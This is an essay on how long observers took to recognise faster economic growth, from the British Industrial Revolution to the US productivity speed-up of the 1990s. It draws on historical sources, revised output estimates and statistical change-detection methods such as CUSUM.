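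The French economist Michel Chevalier complained that such visitors marvelled at the ships, chimneys and gaslights but never asked what had caused the wealth. His complaint seems fair. Travellers wrote down whatever differed from home and borrowed one another's images, and neither required a view about growth rates. They also came late, since the Industrial Revolution was already 35 to 55 years old by 1815. Riello and O'Brien found that eighteenth-century travellers had described similar things without any clear sense that Britain was exceptional.

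The British who wrote about industry mostly described the harm it did. The poet Robert Southey held that manufacturing produced physical and moral evil in proportion to the wealth it created. Parliament had similar concerns. In 1816 a House of Commons committee took evidence on children in cotton mills and other factories, and later inquiries dealt with working hours and the health of towns. The reports contain much about the new industries, but the members who commissioned them wanted to know how workers lived, not how fast the economy was growing.

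### What an observer could have counted

Writing in 1820, Owen thought nobody would dispute that Britain's productive power had increased enormously, but he said no one could estimate it accurately "for want of proper data". But some useful data existed, and a patient observer could have put together something like the following.

| Quantity | Rounded figures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton imports | 4 million pounds in 1764, 31 million in 1790, 56 million in 1800 | 8%, then 6% |
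| Pig iron output | 68,000 tons in 1788, 125,000 in 1796, 250,000 in 1806 | 8%, then 7% |
| English patents | 200 in the 1760s, 650 in the 1790s | 4% |
| Population of England and Wales | 8.9 million in 1801, 10.2 million in 1811, 12 million in 1821 | 1.3%, then 1.7% |

The acceleration was clearest in cotton. Britain imported about 2 million pounds of cotton in 1701, and imports grew by only about 1% a year until 1764. A clerk who compared the customs ledgers in 1790 could have seen that growth had since risen to about 8% a year, but 1790 was already ten to thirty years after the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution. Edward Baines, a newspaper editor in Leeds, did not publish the long run of figures until 1835, in a history of the cotton industry.

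The other series were harder to use. Nobody counted iron output every year, and the totals for 1796 and 1806 exist because ministers were considering new taxes. Government offices held the patents, which had no complete index until the 1850s. Patent counts also reflect how many people thought an idea worth the fees, and that number may rise for reasons unrelated to growth.

Until the third count in 1821, the census alone could not show whether population growth was accelerating, because comparing two growth rates takes three counts. Parish registers offered a rough substitute for earlier years, since clergy had recorded baptisms and burials for centuries.

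Even people with good figures had to interpret them. The early censuses worried the authorities, who feared that the growing population would need more poor relief than the country could afford. Readers of Malthus saw rapid population growth as a sign of trouble ahead. Wrigley regards the same growth as some of the best evidence that something remarkable was happening, because output per head did not fall. He argues that in any earlier period, such an increase would probably have lowered living standards substantially.

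None of these series measured the whole economy. In an example from Mokyr, a modern sector starts as a tenth of the economy and grows at 4% a year, while the rest grows at 1%. The modern sector takes about 74 years to become half of the total, so cotton and iron could boom for decades before the economy's average growth rate changed much.

An observer needed a yearly figure for national income, corrected for changes in prices, and nobody produced one. A few people made estimates for single years. Gregory King put the income of England and Wales in 1688 at about £43.5 million, and Colquhoun put that of Great Britain and Ireland in 1812 at about £430 million. The second figure is about ten times the first, but it covers two more countries and reflects high wartime prices. Nobody could have calculated a reliable growth rate from the two, let alone identified when growth had changed.

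In a 1962 book, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the first determined effort to measure the growth of the whole British economy over this period. They found a marked acceleration from about 1785, but later researchers have concluded that output per head hardly sped up before the 1830s.

### How the event got its name

The earliest known uses of the phrase "industrial revolution" are French. In 1799 Louis-Guillaume Otto, a diplomat, wrote that the industrial revolution had begun in France. Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, cites the remark to support his argument that growth sped up across much of Europe, not only in Britain. He also quotes a Frenchman of the 1770s who thought "a great revolution" was under way in Europe's commerce.

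These remarks came early, but they are weak evidence that anyone had detected faster growth. By 1799 the French had lived through ten years of political revolution, and the word "revolution" was in wide use. *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions* (Corfield, 2014) shows that eighteenth-century writers in Britain, too, applied it to social and commercial changes, some of them so gradual that historians now call them evolutionary. Later in the century they used it for economic change as well. People who use a word this freely will sometimes apply it to a change that turns out to be lasting.

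The phrase "industrial revolution" spread slowly. The chemist and politician Jean-Antoine Chaptal used it in 1819. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui, who had toured Britain in 1823, used it in 1837, and the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne followed in 1839. Friedrich Engels used it in his 1845 study of the English working class. It became popular in English only through the lectures that the Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee gave in 1880 and 1881, which were published as a book in 1884.

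| Use of the name | Date | Years after 1760 | Years after 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 1799 | 39 | 19 |
| Blanqui | 1837 | 77 | 57 |
| Engels | 1845 | 85 | 65 |
| Toynbee's lectures | 1880 | 120 | 100 |

In *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley treats the fact that the term "industrial revolution" came into common use late as indirect evidence that people had not understood what was happening. Mokyr rejects this sort of inference, pointing out that Romans did not say they lived in classical antiquity and that the term "Middle Ages" first appeared in a book of 1688. He seems right that people can know about an event long before they agree on what to call it. Riello and O'Brien give a political reason why the term "industrial revolution" caught on abroad. Many Europeans believed that Britain had defeated Napoleon because of its economy, and the idea of an industrial revolution in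 Britain helped them explain why France's political revolution had failed.

For Toynbee, the essence of the Industrial Revolution was that competition replaced the medieval rules on producing and distributing wealth. According to Mokyr, historians began to equate it with economic growth only many decades after the idea first appeared. The hundred years between 1780 and Toynbee's lectures therefore do not measure how long people took to notice faster growth.

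Even after Toynbee, the British argued over whether there had been a sharp break. *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes how both sides of the trade debates of about 1890 to 1914 used this history. Free traders emphasised slow growth before 1760 and the machines that came afterwards. Supporters of tariffs preferred a story of gradual change in which the state and the empire played a large part.

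### Seeing a change, and expecting it to last

Much of the disagreement between historians goes away once we distinguish between recognising that an industry was changing, that the whole economy was growing faster, and that the faster growth would last. People reached these conclusions at very different times.

| What people recognised | Who recognised it | When | Years after 1760–1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
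| An industry was changing | Colquhoun and Owen, in print | 1806 to 1815 | 26 to 55 |
| The whole economy was growing faster | Owen, without data | 1820 | 40 to 60 |
| The faster growth would last | The generation of Karl Marx, though not everyone in it | 1840s | 60 to 89 |

People in the textile trade surely knew that their industry was changing before Colquhoun said so in print. Samuel Crompton, who invented a spinning machine called the mule, toured the mills in 1811 and counted more than four million mule spindles. He used the count to support a claim for a reward, and Parliament granted him £5,000 the following year. Colquhoun's thirty years date the start of the change to the 1780s or slightly earlier. Owen wrote in 1820 that productive power had risen especially during the last half century, which dates the start to about 1770. Both men placed the start roughly where historians now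 do, but only decades after it happened.

It is harder to find anyone who claimed that the whole economy was growing faster. Owen came closest when he said that improvements had reached every branch of production in the empire to some degree, but he was generalising from what he knew and admitted that he couldn't measure the result. Baines, George Porter (whose *The Progress of the Nation* began to appear in 1836) and other writers gathered statistics to celebrate Britain's increasing wealth. Their tables showed that the country was getting richer, but a country also gets richer when it grows steadily at its old rate. If the revised estimates are correct, anyone who said in 1814 that income per head was growing much faster than before would have been wrong, or at least premature.

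Mokyr says that nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress of manufacturing was temporary, and some economists believed on theoretical grounds that it was. Many foreign visitors agreed, for their own reasons. Giacomo Beltrami, an Italian traveller, thought farming was permanent, whereas commercial industry waxed and waned like the moon. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say expected English manufacturing to decline and blamed the English taste for Gothic design. In 1851 a Swiss steelmaker named Fischer returned to the Soho works in Birmingham, where Watt and Matthew Boulton had made their name. He found the place decrepit and reflected on how worldly glory passes. That same year, the Great Exhibition in London presented Britain as the workshop of the world.

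Others were more confident. Charles Dupin, a French professor of mechanics, returned from Britain convinced that France could do the same in less time. In 1835 the German historian Friedrich von Raumer wrote that other nations were now moving "at an accelerated pace in the same track". Both expected industrial growth to spread, which is some evidence that they expected it to last.

In his VoxEU article, Wrigley writes that Marx and his contemporaries were the first to see clearly that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising, but they disagreed about what would follow. Marx predicted that workers would be no better off, but North points out that real wages then rose dramatically.

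John Stuart Mill, the dominant economist of the day, published his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1848, the same year Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto*. Mill found some grounds for optimism, but he argued that because the materials of manufacturing came from the land, diminishing returns must eventually apply to factories as well as farms.

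## How long a statistical test takes to confirm faster growth

Economic historians have reconstructed the yearly output figures that John Stuart Mill and his contemporaries lacked. We can use these figures to estimate how long an observer who read each one as it arrived would have needed to confirm that growth had accelerated. That time depends mainly on how much growth rises and how much it normally varies from year to year.

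### Looking back and keeping watch

A historian with a finished series can detect a change in growth more easily than an official who receives one new figure a year. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, distinguish the historian's task of finding and dating changes in retrospect, called offline detection, from the official's task of noticing a change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms, called sequential detection.

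The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method for finding breaks in a finished series in 1998. A historian using it divides the series into segments, each with its own growth rate, tries every possible set of dividing dates, and keeps the set whose fitted lines lie closest to the data. The historian then checks whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance alone could. Each segment must be long enough to give a usable growth rate, so researchers often require it to contain at least 15% of the data. In a series that runs from 1270 to 1870, that is 90 years, so an economist following the rule in 1870 could not have placed a break later than 1780.

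Running such a test again every year doesn't solve the official's problem. A test that wrongly finds a break 5% of the time when used once will eventually find one if it is repeated as new data arrive, even if growth never changes. In 1996 Chia-Shang James Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed requiring stronger evidence as the years pass, so that the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays at 5%. But a change then takes longer to detect if it comes late in the monitoring period.

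### How CUSUM works

The statistician E. S. Page designed an older method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954 for factory inspection. The user accepts some false alarms and chooses the average time between them. To watch for faster growth, the user specifies the old growth rate, a faster rate to look for, and the noise, which is how far a single year's growth typically falls from the average. The user then follows four steps each year.

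1. Score the new figure by how much better the faster rate explains it than the old rate does.
2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, *h*, sound the alarm.

If yearly growth scatters around its average in a bell-shaped curve, the score is

score = (*d* / *s*²) × (growth − midpoint)

where *d* is the rise in the growth rate, *s* is the noise, and the midpoint lies halfway between the old and new rates. A year above the midpoint adds to the total and a year below it subtracts. The invented figures below show a watch for a rise from 2% to 3%, with noise of 2 percentage points. The midpoint is 2.5%, and the score is a quarter of the distance from it.

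| Year | Growth | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9% | −0.4 | 0 (reset) |
| 3 | 4.9% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.7% | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.7% | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 5.3% | +0.7 | 1.4 |

Without the reset, a long period of slow growth would push the total far below zero, and faster growth would have to make up the whole deficit before the test could raise an alarm. A total of 4.6 means that the figures since the last reset are about 100 times as probable under the faster rate as under the old one.

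One good year is weak evidence in this example. A year of 3% growth adds only 0.125, while a recession year with growth of −1.5% subtracts 1, enough to cancel eight years of 3% growth.

### How long the alarm takes

After the change, growth is on average half of *d* above the midpoint. The average score per year is therefore (*d* / *s*²) × (*d* / 2), or *d*²/(2*s*²). Dividing the threshold by this gives the approximate delay:

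expected delay = *h* / (*d*²/(2*s*²))

Users usually set *h* to the natural logarithm of the number of years they will accept between false alarms. For one false alarm a century, *h* is about 4.6. The three cases below use round numbers and don't describe any particular economy.

| Rise in growth | Yearly noise | Average score per year | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 points | 0.014 | About 330 years |
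| 1 point | 2 points | 0.125 | About 37 years |
| 10 points | 2 points | 12.5 | The first annual figure |

The delay is proportional to the square of the noise and inversely proportional to the square of the rise, so doubling the noise or halving the rise makes it four times as long. Reducing false alarms from one a century to one every thousand years raises *h* from 4.6 to 6.9, which makes the delay only 50% longer.

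The delay can reach 330 years, even when the user would accept a false alarm every hundred, because the logarithm rule guarantees only a minimum gap between false alarms, and the actual gap can be much longer. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives a more accurate formula. At a threshold of 4.6, the formula gives an average gap of roughly 8,000 years for the half-point rise and 1,400 years for the one-point rise. A user who would accept a false alarm every century could therefore lower the threshold, and would then wait about 40 years to detect the half-point rise and 15 years to detect the one-point rise.

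An alarm that sounds falsely about once a century would be poor evidence of the half-point rise, though, because it would sound after about 40 years if growth had changed and after about 100 years if it hadn't. Lasting accelerations are also rare. Someone who watched from the beginning of farming to the Industrial Revolution would have had about a hundred false alarms. The longer delays are therefore more realistic for anyone who means to act on the alarm.

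Chance can also make a single delay much shorter or longer than the average. Xie and colleagues simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of the noise after 500 observations, which is too little to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, although the average delay for such a test is well over 200. With a threshold of 1, there was a false alarm at observation 112.

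A better statistical method would not shorten the delay much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no method gives the shortest delay for every possible date of the change. Lorden therefore compared methods by their worst-case delay, and showed in 1971 that CUSUM's is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same threshold-over-score formula as the limit for any method. Detecting the change sooner requires less noisy data or a quantity that speeds up more.

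The yearly growth of British cotton imports rose by about 7 points. Even if that growth also varied by 10 points from year to year, a figure invented for illustration, the formula gives a delay of about 19 years. But the test would have confirmed only that cotton imports were growing faster.

### When the new rate is unknown or arrives slowly

The formula assumes that the user knows the new growth rate in advance, but nobody waiting for an acceleration does. If the user tests for a rise of one point with noise of 2, and growth actually rises by three, the alarm comes after about seven years, compared with four for a test set to the right rate. If growth rises by only half a point, the new average is exactly halfway between the old rate and the rate being tested for. Good and bad years then cancel out, and only a chance run of good years can set off the alarm.

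The user can run several tests at once, each set to a different rise, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so all the thresholds have to go up. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko favour a related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible date of the change, while CUSUM uses only the most likely date. Shiryaev–Roberts is the fastest method when the change is far off and the user starts again after each false alarm, as someone waiting for the next acceleration would have to. This holds only if the user knows the growth rates before and after the change exactly. In experiments they cite, looking for the wrong new rate could slow the procedure severely.

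A gradual rise takes longer to detect because the early years contain almost no evidence. Suppose growth climbs from 2% to 4% over a century, or 0.02 percentage points a year, with noise of 2 points. Even a test that adds up yearly scores and is given the path in advance would need about 65 years to confirm the rise. By then growth would have risen by 1.3 points, and a sudden rise of that size would have taken only about 22 years to confirm. If growth climbed by half a point a year, the test would need a little under eight years.

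### How British growth shrank in the estimates

Historians have had to revise their estimates of Britain's acceleration. In Deane and Cole's 1962 estimates, output per head grew after 1785 at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the eighteenth century. In a 1985 book, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts re-estimated its growth at 0.31% a year in 1700–1760, 0.01% in 1760–1780, 0.35% in 1780–1801 and 0.52% in 1801–1831. On these figures, anyone tracking output per head in the first twenty years of the Industrial Revolution would have seen growth almost stop.

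| Estimate | Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole (1962) | Output per head, 1760–1831 | 87% in total |
| Crafts (1985) | Output per head, 1760–1831 | 29% in total |
| Deane and Cole (1962) | Output per worker, 1800–1830 | 1.3% a year |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | Output per worker, 1780–1830 | 0.38% a year |
| Broadberry and colleagues (2015) | Output per worker, 1770–1830 | Just under 0.4% a year |

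Deane and Cole used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output. They also relied too much on overseas trade, which was growing unusually fast. Knick Harley, who worked with Crafts on the 1992 estimates, showed that cotton, iron and steam accounted for less than a quarter of British manufacturing even in the 1840s. An index that gives such industries too much weight makes the whole economy appear to accelerate when they do.

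Estimates of the economy's size around 1850 have hardly changed since 1962, as Wrigley observes, so the revised, slower growth rates before then imply a larger economy at the start. Crafts's growth rates imply that national output in 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had thought.

Berg and Hudson objected that the lower estimates assumed too little change in services and missed small firms. The objection has some force, because small workshops left few records and their innovations may not appear in the sources. But Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later made separate yearly estimates for farming, industry and services, and found much the same growth as the lower estimates. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, takes their figures as firmer evidence that Deane and Cole's 1.3% was much too high.

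A revision of this size greatly changes how long it takes to detect faster growth. If growth had previously been about 0.3% a year, Deane and Cole's estimate of 1.3% would be a rise of one percentage point, and Crafts's 0.52% would be a rise of roughly a fifth of a point. With noise of 3 points, the formula gives about 80 years to confirm the larger rise and more than 2,000 to confirm the smaller.

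### Dating the change with complete series

Broadberry and colleagues' figures cover every year from 1270 to 1870, for England before 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extended them to 1913 and looked for changes in the growth rate. They first fitted a smooth curve to the data without specifying any break dates. On this curve, total output grew fastest in 1851, at 2.41% a year, with a 95% range of 0.81% to 4.01%. Yearly growth varied so much that no difference in trend growth between periods was statistically significant, which means this method did not establish that growth sped up, even with six centuries of data.

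Crafts and Mills thought this was too pessimistic and instead fitted straight lines with breaks between them. They chose the break dates by eye, guided by Broadberry and colleagues' account, and then checked that nearby dates did not fit better.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per head | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| To 1663, apart from a jump at the Black Death | 0.03% | 0.00% to 0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68% to 1.00% |
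| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21% to 0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97% to 1.09% |

These ranges are far narrower because the calculation treats the break dates as known, but those dates are disputed. In 2013 David Greasley and two colleagues used largely the same data, with modern figures added, and found breaks at 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills call that analysis superficial because dating the breaks was not its main purpose. The date also depends on which quantity is measured. Crafts and Mills place the break in total output at 1781, when growth rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year. Population growth had sped up too, so total output accelerated about forty years before output per head did.

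In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated productivity, the amount people can produce from given inputs, from wages and population instead of output. Wages and population are among the best-recorded quantities of the period. When land is limited, more workers mean lower wages, unless productivity rises. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved England's population and real wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had hardly changed. Later in the seventeenth century, population and wages rose together, which suggests that productivity was growing.

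In logarithms, their simplest model is

wage = constant + productivity − α × population

The Black Death can be used to estimate α because it changed population suddenly for reasons unrelated to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α at 0.70 from the changes in population and wages between the 1340s and the 1360s, which means that a 10% larger population lowers wages by about 7%. They then subtracted the effect of population from the wage record and treated what remained as productivity.

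They estimated the date of the first break, allowing any decade between 1550 and 1800. The most likely decade was the 1600s, but the probability that the break came before 1640 was only 60%, and before 1680 only 73%. They fixed the second break at 1810 in advance. Their main estimates are zero productivity growth before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

The last figure depends heavily on how the model treats land. If land remains as important to production as before, the estimate of productivity growth after 1800 is 16% a decade, or 19% in the simplest model. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer to assume that land became less important as coal and steam replaced wood and muscle, which attributes less of the growth to productivity.

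Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson have also changed their estimates between versions. The original abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gives growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810. Their 2023 draft moved the second speed-up to 1770 and put growth at 3% a decade before it and 6% after. The journal version (2025) lowered the earlier rate to 2%. All three versions date the first speed-up to 1600.

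Even for the earliest period, before 1600, the 95% range for productivity growth runs from −1% to 2% a decade. That range easily includes the growth of about 0.4% a decade that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. Three and a half centuries of data are therefore not enough to distinguish no growth from very slow growth.

*Growth, War, and Pandemics* estimates its break dates from the data and concludes that output per head in Britain has trended upward since the Black Death, about three centuries before Crafts and Mills's first break.

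| Study | Quantity | First speed-up | Later speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Growth, War, and Pandemics* | Output per head | After the Black Death of 1348 | None given for Britain |
| Greasley and colleagues | British output | 1582 | 1853 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | Productivity | 1600 | 1810, set in advance |
| Crafts and Mills | Output per head | 1663 | 1822 |
| Crafts and Mills | Total output | 1476, after a long decline | 1781 |

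Some of this spread comes from measuring different things, but the dates for output per head alone still differ by about three centuries, even though these researchers all have complete series and know what happened afterwards. The later speed-up was mostly larger than the first, and the dates for it fall within about seventy years of one another. The delay formula would lead us to expect this, since larger changes are easier to date.

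Someone watching for an acceleration has one advantage over these historians, because they can notice that growth has risen without knowing exactly when the rise began. All these studies agree that Britain was growing faster in 1850 than in 1500.

### How soon a reader of modern figures could have known

The delay formula treats each year's growth as independent of the last, so under it a bad harvest lowers output permanently. Crafts and Mills found that British output usually returned to its trend fairly soon after a shock. If so, an observer can compare output with the old trend. After an acceleration, the gap between them widens every year, while the noise around the trend stays about the same size.

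This makes a very large difference. The rough calculations below use a threshold of 4.6 and Crafts and Mills's fitted values, with yearly noise of about 5.5%.

| Break | Rise in growth | Delay if shocks last | Delay if shocks fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, 1781 | 1.44 points | About 130 years | About 13 years |
| Output per head, 1822 | 0.76 points | About 480 years | About 21 years |

On the favourable assumption, a reader of the modern series who also knew the old and new trends exactly could have confirmed faster growth in total output by the mid-1790s and in output per head by about 1843.

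Choosing between the two columns requires knowing whether shocks fade, and Crafts and Mills's own tests suggest that this is hard to tell beforehand. In the data from 1663 onwards, they found evidence that shocks fade only after allowing for the breaks at 1707 and 1822. Someone who had not yet recognised an acceleration could therefore have concluded that shocks last, and kept waiting for confirmation.

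The faster growth that began in 1663 would have posed a different problem, because most of the increase did not last. Growth rose by 0.81 points, and by the same calculation a test could have confirmed the rise in about twenty years if shocks fade. The Economics Observatory, a site on which economists answer questions from the public, attributes the boom to building in London, better transport and farming, shipbuilding and new financial institutions. By about 1720, output per head had lost roughly a third of what it had gained. Someone who raised the alarm in the 1680s would have been right that growth had risen, but in Crafts and Mills's figures about 70% of the rise was gone after 1707.

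## Speed-ups watched with modern statistics since 1950

Since the late 1940s the US government has published quarterly figures for output and hours worked. The old releases survive, so we can see what observers knew at each date and directly measure how long they took to notice a speed-up. The most useful series is labour productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, because it leaves out growth that comes only from more people working.

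US labour productivity grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by about 1.5% until 1995, by about 3% again until around 2004, and then more slowly. The mid-1990s speed-up is the best test of whether modern observers can notice an acceleration early, because it was large for a rich country and economists argued about it while it was happening.

### What the first figures showed

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the productivity figures available to economists each January. The figure for the latest year in each column is partly an estimate because fourth-quarter data had not yet been published.

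| Growth in | As known in January 1997 | January 1998 | January 1999 | January 2000 | January 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1996 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1997 | | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1998 | | | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 1999 | | | | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Someone who studied the figures in January 1997 would have concluded that productivity growth had slowed. Two years later, the estimate of growth in 1996 had more than tripled.

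Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had already stopped believing the productivity figures. In 1996 he noted that companies were spending heavily on computers and earning high profits, while prices rose slowly despite low unemployment. If output per hour really was growing slowly, rising pay should have cut into profits or pushed up prices. He also asked his staff to break the figures down by industry, and the results implied that productivity in many services had been falling for years, which he found implausible. That September he argued successfully against raising interest rates.

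Greenspan was right that the figures for 1996 were too low, but part of his argument was weak evidence of an acceleration. If statisticians had underestimated productivity in services for decades, growth had been higher all along and need not have risen. The profits and prices were better evidence because they had changed recently. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), observe that the early optimists seem to have relied on something other than the productivity data, which many people distrusted.

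Other economists took longer to recognise the speed-up. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, put trend productivity growth at 1.1% a year, the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon, a prominent sceptic about the "new economy", raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. In 2000 he still attributed about half of the speed-up to the business cycle and thought that much of the rest was confined to the computer industry.

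The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 1994 that computers were too small a part of the country's equipment to add much to growth. By 2000 they had changed their minds, and estimated that making and using information technology accounted for about two thirds of the rise in productivity growth from the first half of the 1990s to the second.

The official forecasters revised their estimates at about the same time. The table gives estimates of long-run productivity growth from the Congressional Budget Office, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each published early in the year.

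| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Part of the jump in the professional forecasters' long-run growth estimates in 2000 came from a change in definitions. In late 1999 statisticians changed how they measured national output, and the forecasters said at the time that this had raised their estimates by about 0.2 percentage points. That leaves about half a point of the increase to explain. The revision raised estimated growth by 0.4 points a year for 1987–1994 but by only 0.2 points for 1995–1998, so if anything it made the acceleration look smaller.

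### How slowly forecasters learned

Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces these forecasts. The forecaster starts with an estimate of trend growth and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new figure:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

This is a basic form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy observations. The right value of λ depends on how much the trend changes relative to temporary ups and downs. Edge and colleagues used 0.115, which is right if the trend's typical yearly change is about an eighth the size of the noise. That value came from an earlier study of US output and was very uncertain. The 90% range around one similar estimate included zero, which would be right if the trend never changed.

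With λ at 0.115, the forecaster learns slowly even when the data are clear. Suppose trend growth jumps from 1.5% to 3%, and actual growth is exactly 3% every year afterwards. The forecaster's estimate of trend growth rises to 1.7% after one year, 2.2% after five and 2.6% after ten.

A forecaster who reacts more strongly to new data learns faster but makes more mistakes. Edge and colleagues tried a λ of 0.219 on 1970s data. Because of one recession, the estimated trend fell from 2.8% in January 1974 to 1.3% a year later, then recovered to 1.9% by 1977.

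Inaccurate early data explain less of the delay than one might expect. Between 1995 and 2000, the rule's estimate rose by 0.6 points when Edge and colleagues used the figures available at the time, but by only 0.2 points when they used the revised figures of 2004. The early figures made forecasters too pessimistic in 1997 and made the later correction abrupt. But even with the revised figures from the start, a forecaster using this rule would have seen little of the speed-up by 2000, because productivity growth averaged only about 1.6% in 1995–1997 and the strongest years came later.

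Economists were no quicker to notice the slowdown of 1973. The Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Academic economists began to agree only in the late 1970s that growth had slowed. Many economists believe that the delay led policymakers to overestimate how much the economy could produce and set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

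People also react to a speed-up before they recognise it, and their reactions can disguise it. Edge and colleagues simulated an economy in which people learn gradually that productivity growth has risen for good. At first they treat the gains as mostly temporary, which leads to a long boom in hiring and investment. An unrecognised acceleration may therefore look like an ordinary boom. Long-term interest rates rise only slowly in the simulation, so the bond market gives little early warning.

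The year-to-year noise in productivity growth was about as large as the changes of 1973 and the mid-1990s. The CUSUM test described earlier, set to allow one false alarm a century, takes about nine years to detect a change of that size. The fast growth that began around 1996 lasted until about 2004, so someone using the test with this setting would have confirmed the speed-up at about the time it ended.

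### A running probability of fast growth

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then both at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to shorten the delay by using more data. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003) they argued that productivity figures alone give too little evidence of a change in trend. Economic theory implies that pay and consumer spending grow in step with productivity over the long run, so Kahn and Rich looked for the trend that all three share.

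Their model uses output per hour, real pay per hour, real consumer spending divided by hours worked, and hours worked. It splits each series into three parts:

series = γ × shared trend + λ × business cycle + movements of its own

Here γ and λ measure how strongly a series follows the trend and the cycle, respectively (this λ is not the λ in the forecasters' rule above). The first three series have the same γ. Hours worked have a γ of zero, so they help only to identify booms and recessions.

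The shared trend switches between two regimes, a fast one with growth of about 2.9% a year and a slow one with about 1.3%. The model's inputs don't include the dates of the switches. Each quarter, the model updates the probability that the economy is in the fast regime by first allowing for a small chance of a switch and then comparing how well each regime explains the new data.

A simplified yearly version shows why the extra series help. Suppose the observer starts with a 5% probability that growth is fast, each regime lasts fifteen years on average, and growth is then exactly 2.9% every year.

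| Years of fast growth | Probability of the fast regime, noise of 1.5 points | Probability with half the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 55% |
| 2 | 34% | 92% |
| 5 | 74% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |

The first column of probabilities roughly applies to an observer who has only productivity figures. Halving the noise, which a good set of additional series might do, cuts the time needed to reach a 90% probability from ten years to two.

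Kahn and Rich tested the full model on the data available each August from 1993. Looking back from 2006, they dated the speed-up to about 1997. The probability of fast growth, estimated from the data available at the time, rose distinctly in 1998 and by 1999 almost matched the estimate made in hindsight. They concluded that the model could have given a first sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. Most economists accepted the change only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing well even though the boom had ended.

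This is the best evidence that modern methods can shorten a detection delay, but Kahn and Rich built the model after the event. They knew that the postwar record contained a fast period and a slow one, and that pay and spending had followed productivity when they chose their series. An observer in 1996 would have had to choose the series without that knowledge. The model also includes only two growth rates, so it is designed to detect a return to the rate of 1948–1973, not a shift to an unprecedented rate.

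They also tried adding share prices, which respond faster than output. But share prices were too volatile to help and made the probabilities fluctuate even in hindsight.

### The alarm of 2005

From the middle of 2005, sluggish pay raised the model's estimated probability that slow growth had returned. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards, and the probability fell below 5%. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and reported that trend growth was still nearly 3%.

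Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, explain that nine months later, between June and August 2007, the model suddenly assigned a high probability to slow growth going back to 2004. Some of the delay came from the need to gather evidence, but the main trigger was a data revision that lowered estimated growth over the previous three years. The 2005 warning had therefore come about a year after a real slowdown began, and the data that seemed to refute it were wrong.

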